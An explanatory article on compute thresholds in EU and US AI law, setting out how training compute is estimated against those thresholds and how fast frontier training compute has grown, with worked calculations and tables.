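# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the measured growth of training compute

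## What compute thresholds are and where the law has set them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that a law or regulation sets. A developer is allowed to use more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence model, but it then takes on legal duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous capabilities or publishing a safety plan. A developer that stays below the threshold has fewer duties or none. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, and the US federal government had its own threshold from October 2023 until January 2025. US export controls apply a related idea to hardware by classifying chips according to computing performance, but they group destination countries on grounds of national security and foreign policy.

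Nearly all these thresholds are fixed numbers, but the compute used to train the largest models has grown severalfold a year since about 2010. A threshold that covers no models in the year it is adopted can therefore cover many a few years later, without any change to the law.

### The quantity and its scale

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds data through the model, compares the output with what it should have been, and adjusts the parameters. This is all arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

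Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 1,000 of these chips running for a year, and more in practice, because chips do not sustain their rated speed through a real training run.

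The notation 10^25 means a one followed by 25 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Charts of training compute use a logarithmic axis, which gives every order of magnitude the same length. On an ordinary axis one metre long that ended at 10^26, 10^25 would be ten centimetres from zero, and 10^23, a figure that appears in both European and American rules, would be one millimetre from zero. Smaller models would be too close to zero to tell apart. A logarithmic axis also suits training compute because growth by a constant factor each year appears on it as a straight line. The fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler cite is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or one order of magnitude every 20 months.

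GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably falls between the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26. Outside estimates put its training compute above 10^25, and according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26 as of July 2024. A model at 2 × 10^25 is close to the EU threshold on the chart, but its developer would need five times as much compute to reach the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic and excluding staff and any computing beyond the main run.

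Two training runs of similar size can have different legal consequences if a threshold falls between them. Runs of 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differ by about a fifth, and their marks would almost touch on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, however, only the larger run triggers duties.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and puts extra duties on the providers of those with "systemic risk". According to *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate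 a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include its number of users. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, and the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

A lower European threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidance, as summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a general-purpose model should be trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, be able to generate language or to generate images or video from text, and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The compute figure is only indicative, so a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough, and a model above it may not qualify, for instance one that only models the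 weather.

The first US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2023). It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both figures applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

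State laws kept the federal figure. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and LegiPlex (2026) dates the amending law to 27 March 2026. The original bill used the 10^26 threshold but also required a compute cost above 100 million dollars. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version conforms to California's definition, and the amended text contains no cost test for models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)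 Act*).

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the definition nearly word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template across the three states, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold matches the one in the rescinded federal order.

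South Korea's AI Basic Act also ties safety duties to a threshold of cumulative training compute, but the presidential decree in force sets the threshold.

| Instrument | Training compute | Date and status | Duties above the line | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its infrastructure | AI Act Service Desk; Heim and Koessler for the duties |
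| European Commission guidelines | At least 10^23, with two further conditions | July 2025; indicative | Documentation, transparency and a copyright policy, as for every general-purpose model | Technology's Legal Edge; Heim and Koessler for the duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023; rescinded January 2025 | Report planned and ongoing development, protection of the model weights and results of adversarial ("red-team") tests | Federal Register |
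| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | All developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Above 500 million dollars of revenue: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above 500 million dollars: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the oversight office's costs | New York State Senate |
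| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Above 500 million dollars: yearly disclosure statement from 2027; safety framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

In the three states, crossing the compute threshold alone triggers few duties. A company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations but revenue below 500 million dollars has to publish, at release, little more than a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages and output types, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirements for a safety framework, risk summaries and, in Illinois, an audit apply only to developers that also had more than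 500 million dollars in revenue, including that of affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. New York's main penalty clause, which sets fines of up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones, applies only to these large developers.

### Compute as a first filter

Legislators care about what a model can do, and the number of operations used to train it is indirect evidence of that. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of the model's error on its training or test data; researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm when they are misused or fail, partly because more people rely on them.

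Training compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability is only loosely related to risk. Performance on some tasks fell as models grew, though on some of these it recovered with further scaling. Some abilities improve, or seem to improve, in jumps. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm and on how well institutions can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

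They still argue for using training compute, for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it as a single figure from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. The figure is known early because developers budget for a run on tens of thousands of chips before starting it, so duties such as guarding the weights can begin during training. Outsiders can verify it, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to evade the measure without weakening the model, because with given algorithms, less compute produces a less capable model. By contrast, a developer might hold down a model's score on a particular benchmark with little sacrifice. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

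The main problem with the alternatives to compute thresholds is timing. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they require a trained model, and the number of users is known only after release.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties based on it should be. Compute should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look and to trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results should then determine which safeguards apply. They point to similar first steps elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. They allow a few precautionary safeguards to be based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

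The federal order fits that rule well, since it mostly required reports. The AI Act goes further by requiring mitigation and cybersecurity, although the provider's right to rebut the presumption softens this. Heim and Koessler argued that codes of practice should tie the mitigations to evaluation results. The state laws work in two stages. Compute and revenue determine which developers must write a safety framework. In that framework, the developer, rather than the regulator, must set the capability thresholds at which it will regard a model as potentially catastrophic and describe how it applies mitigations.

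Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Heim and Koessler answer in their paper, doubts that compute tracks risk well enough and warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Using compute as a first filter partly answers this objection, because a harmless model above the threshold faces only some extra paperwork and testing. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage unless the law provides another way to include it. EU law does so by giving the Commission the power to designate models, while California's definition has no equivalent. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

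### Above the frontier or at it

How many models a compute threshold covers depends on how much compute the largest models have used when legislators set it. Heim and Koessler compare the options as of mid-2024. A threshold of 10^26 was above the frontier, so it would cover only models larger than any yet known, whose capabilities nobody could predict well, and would miss existing models that might prove dangerous. A threshold of 10^25 included the frontier, so governments could check companies' claims about the safety of their best models. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wide margin of safety but imposed duties on many developers of models that later turned out to be harmless.

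In October 2023, the US order adopted the highest of these thresholds, the one most likely to miss a risky model. That threshold was meant for future models, and nine months later no developer had officially reported a model above it. By then, however, one estimate already put a model above the order's biological threshold of 10^23. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to matter would cover many developers. There is also little research on scaling laws for these tools.

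The EU deliberately chose a threshold, 10^25 FLOP, that the industry had already passed. When its institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, GPT-4 had been on the market for nine months. By July 2024, the list of models above 10^25 contained one whose training compute was officially reported, Inflection-2, and several whose compute was estimated, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as the figure that the Act "initially lays down" to capture the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with whichever models are most advanced at the time. Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold would have to change as those models advance, and the Act gives the Commission power to amend it.

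The American threshold has stayed at 10^26 since 2023, when no known model exceeded it. By the time Illinois adopted it in 2026, some models did. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which is a law firm's note to clients and not a systematic count, puts the number of models above the threshold at "only a handful".

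## Estimating a model's training compute and placing it against a threshold

Applying a compute threshold requires estimating each model's training compute. Developers have their own records, but outsiders often have to work from a model's size, a remark about its cost, or its test scores. Both groups can use the same two standard calculations. One counts the arithmetic operations that training requires, and the other counts the time that chips spent on training.

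### Counting the arithmetic

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so passing data forward through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Together that makes 6 FLOP, and the usual approximation is:

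training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists the same figure in its database of more than 3,700 AI models. This is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below the American threshold of 10^26.

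"Training tokens" means tokens processed, including repeats. One small model that the European Commission examined was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so the number to use in the estimate is about 10 trillion.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Such a model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the parameters a token skips do no arithmetic for it. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose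 AI models* (2025) offer the same shortcut using total parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For other designs, a provider multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each pass.

The approximation can also be off for dense models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The approximation gives 9.6 × 10^18 when applied to all 213 million parameters, mainly because almost a third of them are in word lookup tables, which require no multiplication. For long inputs, the approximation underestimates compute because it leaves out the comparisons a transformer makes between each token and others in the text, which take more compute as the text gets longer.

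### Counting chip time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. At a rated speed of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

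The arithmetic count for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to the figure the European Commission uses. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so training the model would take about 27 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 16,000 chips. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the number of tokens would have to guess the utilisation, and would estimate 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% or 4.8 × 10^25 at 50%. The hardware method agrees with the arithmetic count only if that guess is right, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details.

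The two methods can also disagree for reasons other than utilisation. Chip-hours may include interrupted runs and tests. Chips often repeat part of the forward calculation to save memory, and a utilisation rate that includes this repeated work gives a higher total than the factor of six does. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and Epoch AI found that its estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, could vary by a factor of four because the format and chip settings were unknown. Some sources count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two.

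One model in the annex to the guidelines shows how widely the two estimates can differ. The European Commission justifies its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP with eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters. "Model H" has one billion parameters, and its published model card reports 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the arithmetic count to reach the same total, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number given for any other model in the annex. It seems more likely that the chips ran far below half their rated speed, or that the hours include work other than training this one model. If Model H was trained on fewer than 17 trillion tokens, the arithmetic count would put it below the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

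### What the law tells developers to count

Both formulas are usually applied to one main training run, but developers also fine-tune current models on selected examples and train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better answers. They may also use other models to generate training data. A model can fall above or below a threshold depending on whether the compute for these steps is counted.

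For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks for cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main run, fine-tuning and any other compute that updates parameters | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
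| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Training a "parent" model from which the new model learned by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
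| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The exemption for parent models matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. A model that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own stays below the threshold even if its parent used ten times as much, although much of its capability may come from the parent.

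Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. With a 30% error, a model estimated at as little as 7.7 × 10^24 could actually be above 10^25, and one estimated at as much as 1.4 × 10^25 could be below it. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, which providers should make before the main training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission. Otherwise, they should keep monitoring their compute use, even after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Additional training can therefore take a model over the threshold a year after its release.

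The American state laws cover this more briefly. In California's statute, as archived by AGORA, the compute total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same sentence, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* interprets it the same way. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The definitions contain no rule on synthetic data or distillation and no margin of error, so a developer close to the threshold has to decide for itself what counts as part of the "training run".

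### One model, two tiers

When a model is trained on synthetic data, the rule for counting compute can determine whether it crosses a threshold. A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 14 trillion tokens, would use 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would bring the total to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Half a trillion of those tokens came from another model, which has 400 billion parameters. That model generated 2.5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best fifth. Generating text requires only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so producing all 2.5 trillion tokens took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

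| What the developer counts | Total | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, the EU rule if the synthetic data is public | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training plus the samples it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training plus all samples, the EU rule if the data is private | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |

The model is identical in all three rows. Under the guidelines, the developer of the private dataset has to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, while a developer using the same data from a public source does not. The Commission makes this distinction because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

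### Models that someone else modifies

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did, though this criterion is only indicative. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it takes on the corresponding duties.

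The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would capture small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule depends on the original model's training compute, which the modifying company may not know. If the company cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when it does not. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is a tenth of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. But if the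 original developer keeps its figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the same modification exceeds the fallback threshold, and the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

California defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to modify another developer's model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company would count as a provider in the EU because the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. It appears to fall outside California's definition because the compute it used itself is below 10^26 FLOP.

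### Estimating what developers do not publish

The public knows little about the compute behind the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It rated nine of these estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gave no number for eight of the speculative ones. Inflection-2 was still the only model whose figure Epoch AI described as directly reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounted for 19 of the 33 models, none of which had a high-precision estimate. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it.

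More is known about models trained with less compute. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), Epoch AI's first count of models above 10^23 FLOP, confirmed 81 and identified 86 more that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. By July 2025, the count was at least 201 confirmed and 126 possible, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The unconfirmed share had fallen from about half to under two-fifths.

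The laws in force in 2026 do little to make these figures public. A provider that notifies the European Commission must state its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method, but it sends this information to the regulator. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026. In the text archived by AGORA, California's required contents for a transparency report do not include training compute.

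When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders have to infer it. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, it divided a known training cost by a cloud company's prices. Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" led to an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

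Some estimates require judgement. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and recorded its compute as 10^25 FLOP, which put it on the list.

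If no such clues exist, Epoch AI works backwards from test scores. It collects models with known compute and known results on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated, then takes the median across benchmarks. Because newer methods achieve the same score with less compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much computation they use when answering. It also advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from benchmark scores.

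To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute as if it were undisclosed. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The errors matter most near a threshold. The method placed two models above the EU threshold that were actually below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

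Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each confidence level in its database. The interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" values, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its method notes cite GPT-4 as an example of the speculative level. For GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, that interval runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both major thresholds. The list of models above 10^25 rates the same estimate one level better, as low-precision.

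### An estimate close to the line

These intervals can be used to calculate how likely a model's true training compute is to be on the other side of a threshold from its estimate. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP might have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, from 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. Because errors of this kind multiply, it is natural to assume that they are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate.

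The calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the spread. In a bell curve, 90% of the values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The logarithm of 3 (to base 10) is 0.477, so one standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.290 orders of magnitude.
2. Find the distance to the threshold. It is 10^26 / (8 × 10^25) = 1.25 times the estimate, and the logarithm of 1.25 is 0.097.
3. Divide the distance by the spread. The threshold is 0.097 / 0.290 = 0.33 standard deviations above the estimate, and about 37% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

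Comparing the point estimate with the threshold puts the model below 10^26, which will be wrong 37% of the time. A list of ten such models based on point estimates would show none above the threshold, although the expected number is between three and four. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision. Its first row treats the 30% margin that the EU permits as a 90% interval of a factor of 1.3, which is a simplification because the Commission does not attach a probability to the margin.

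| 90% interval, either way | Chance of being above 10^26 | Chance of being above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 8% | Almost 100% |
| Factor of 3 | 37% | 99.9% |
| Factor of 10 | 44% | 93% |
| Factor of 31 | 46% | 84% |

The same estimate is enough to place the model relative to the European threshold at the first two levels of precision, but only the first level is enough for the American threshold of 10^26. As the estimate becomes less precise, the probability that the model is above 10^26 approaches 50%, so a speculative estimate this close to the threshold gives little indication of which side the model is on.

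The percentages hold only if nothing else is known about the model. Evidence that the developer planned the run to end just below 10^26 to avoid the duties should lower the 37%, and evidence that the estimate left out a long reinforcement learning stage should raise it. A dataset can record the resulting probability instead of just labeling the model "below" the threshold.

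## Measuring how fast training compute grows

A threefold error in a compute estimate can put a single model on the wrong side of a threshold, but it matters much less for a trend. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2024, and errors in individual estimates partly cancel out when researchers fit a line to dozens of them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, training compute doubles about every five months.

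### Fitting the line

The fit starts from a list of models, each with a publication date and an estimate of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, constant yearly growth is a straight line:

log10(compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the yearly growth factor is g = 10^b. A slope of 0.70, for example, means 5x a year.

Four well-known models are enough to show the steps. Grok 4 comes from Elon Musk's company xAI.

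| Model | Published | Estimated compute (FLOP) | log10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 25.70 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.70 |

The least-squares line through these points rises by 0.63 a year, so g = 10^0.63, or about 4.3. Leaving out Grok 4 barely changes the result. Four hand-picked models are weak evidence, but Epoch AI applied the same calculation to 333 notable models in a study of data up to May 2024.

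Epoch AI calculates its intervals with a method called the bootstrap. It draws models at random from the list, allowing repeats, refits the line, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the resulting slopes. It therefore reflects chance variation in which models are in the sample, but not any error that all recent estimates share, and it cannot correct for large models that have no estimate.

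### What the choice of models does to the answer

The same method gives growth rates from about 4x to nearly 10x a year, depending on which models go into it. These are Epoch AI's results for periods ending in May 2024:

| Sample | Start | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest models at the time of release | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
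| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | About 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, set a benchmark record, has historical importance or is widely used. Many notable models are small research models, so this sample describes the field as a whole. The date on which a model first reaches a high threshold depends instead on the largest training runs. Compute for these grows by between 5.1x and 5.5x a year, for any cut-off from the top five to the top 20. An older definition, which picked models well above the average size for their period, gives only 3.7x on the same data. Epoch AI's later work on how long training runs last uses the top five, which it calls frontier models.

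The figure of 9.5x a year for language models mostly reflects their catching up with the largest AI systems. In 2017 they used much less training compute than those systems, and they caught up around the time of GPT-3. Their growth then slowed to about 5x a year. A legislator who took 9.5x as the trend would expect a tenfold increase about every year, but the largest language models were taking about 17 months to grow that much.

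The slowdown in the wider frontier around 2018 is harder to interpret. In every bootstrap sample, a line with a bend fits the ten largest models better than a straight one, even after a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early researchers used far less compute than was available, and that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters. The estimate of growth since 2018 also depends on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. They were so large for their time that including them lowers the estimate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

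Another option is to track only the largest training run to date. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* does this with Epoch AI's estimates, month by month up to August 2026. This matches the legal question of when a model first crosses a threshold, but it relies on very few models. Because the series can never fall, an overestimate that sets the record stays in it until a larger run exceeds it. Small samples can also give extreme results. For example, OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone give growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

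Two papers show how much the estimate can change when researchers use samples other than these. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve models chosen as representative, from 2012 to assumed runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and gets 3.5x a year. A line between only the first and last points would give nearly 5x. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the median notable model of each year and gets 48x from 2023 to 2024, then 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. It uses 1.35x as its growth rate, although the same medians give about 8x a year across both years. A yearly median can jump because a different mix of developers published their details, so it doesn't reliably measure how fast any developer's training runs are growing.

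Growth estimates from short periods are also unreliable. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. A sharp slowdown or acceleration could go undetected in two years of such data.

### Spending, faster chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run, so the growth factors of these three quantities also multiply. Epoch AI estimated each growth factor for the ten largest models since 2018. Each quantity's share of the growth in compute is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

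| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | About 27% |

Multiplying these three growth rates gives 3.6x a year, while training compute measured directly in this sample grew 4.2x a year. The two differ because some models lack some of the figures, so each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models for which Epoch AI had all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Better utilisation may have added about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of it.

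The number of chips in a large run grew by about 1.69x a year and the length of the run by about 1.53x, so chip-hours grew by about 2.6x a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose at a similar rate, 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from higher spending on more chips and longer runs, and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

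Training time is the component of compute growth most likely to stop growing. In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time increased by 1.4x a year. Run length has an economic limit because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If a run has to finish by a given date, starting earlier allows a longer run but commits the developer to older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate r, the value of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is highest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is worth 3x a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves by 1.35x a year. That gives r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

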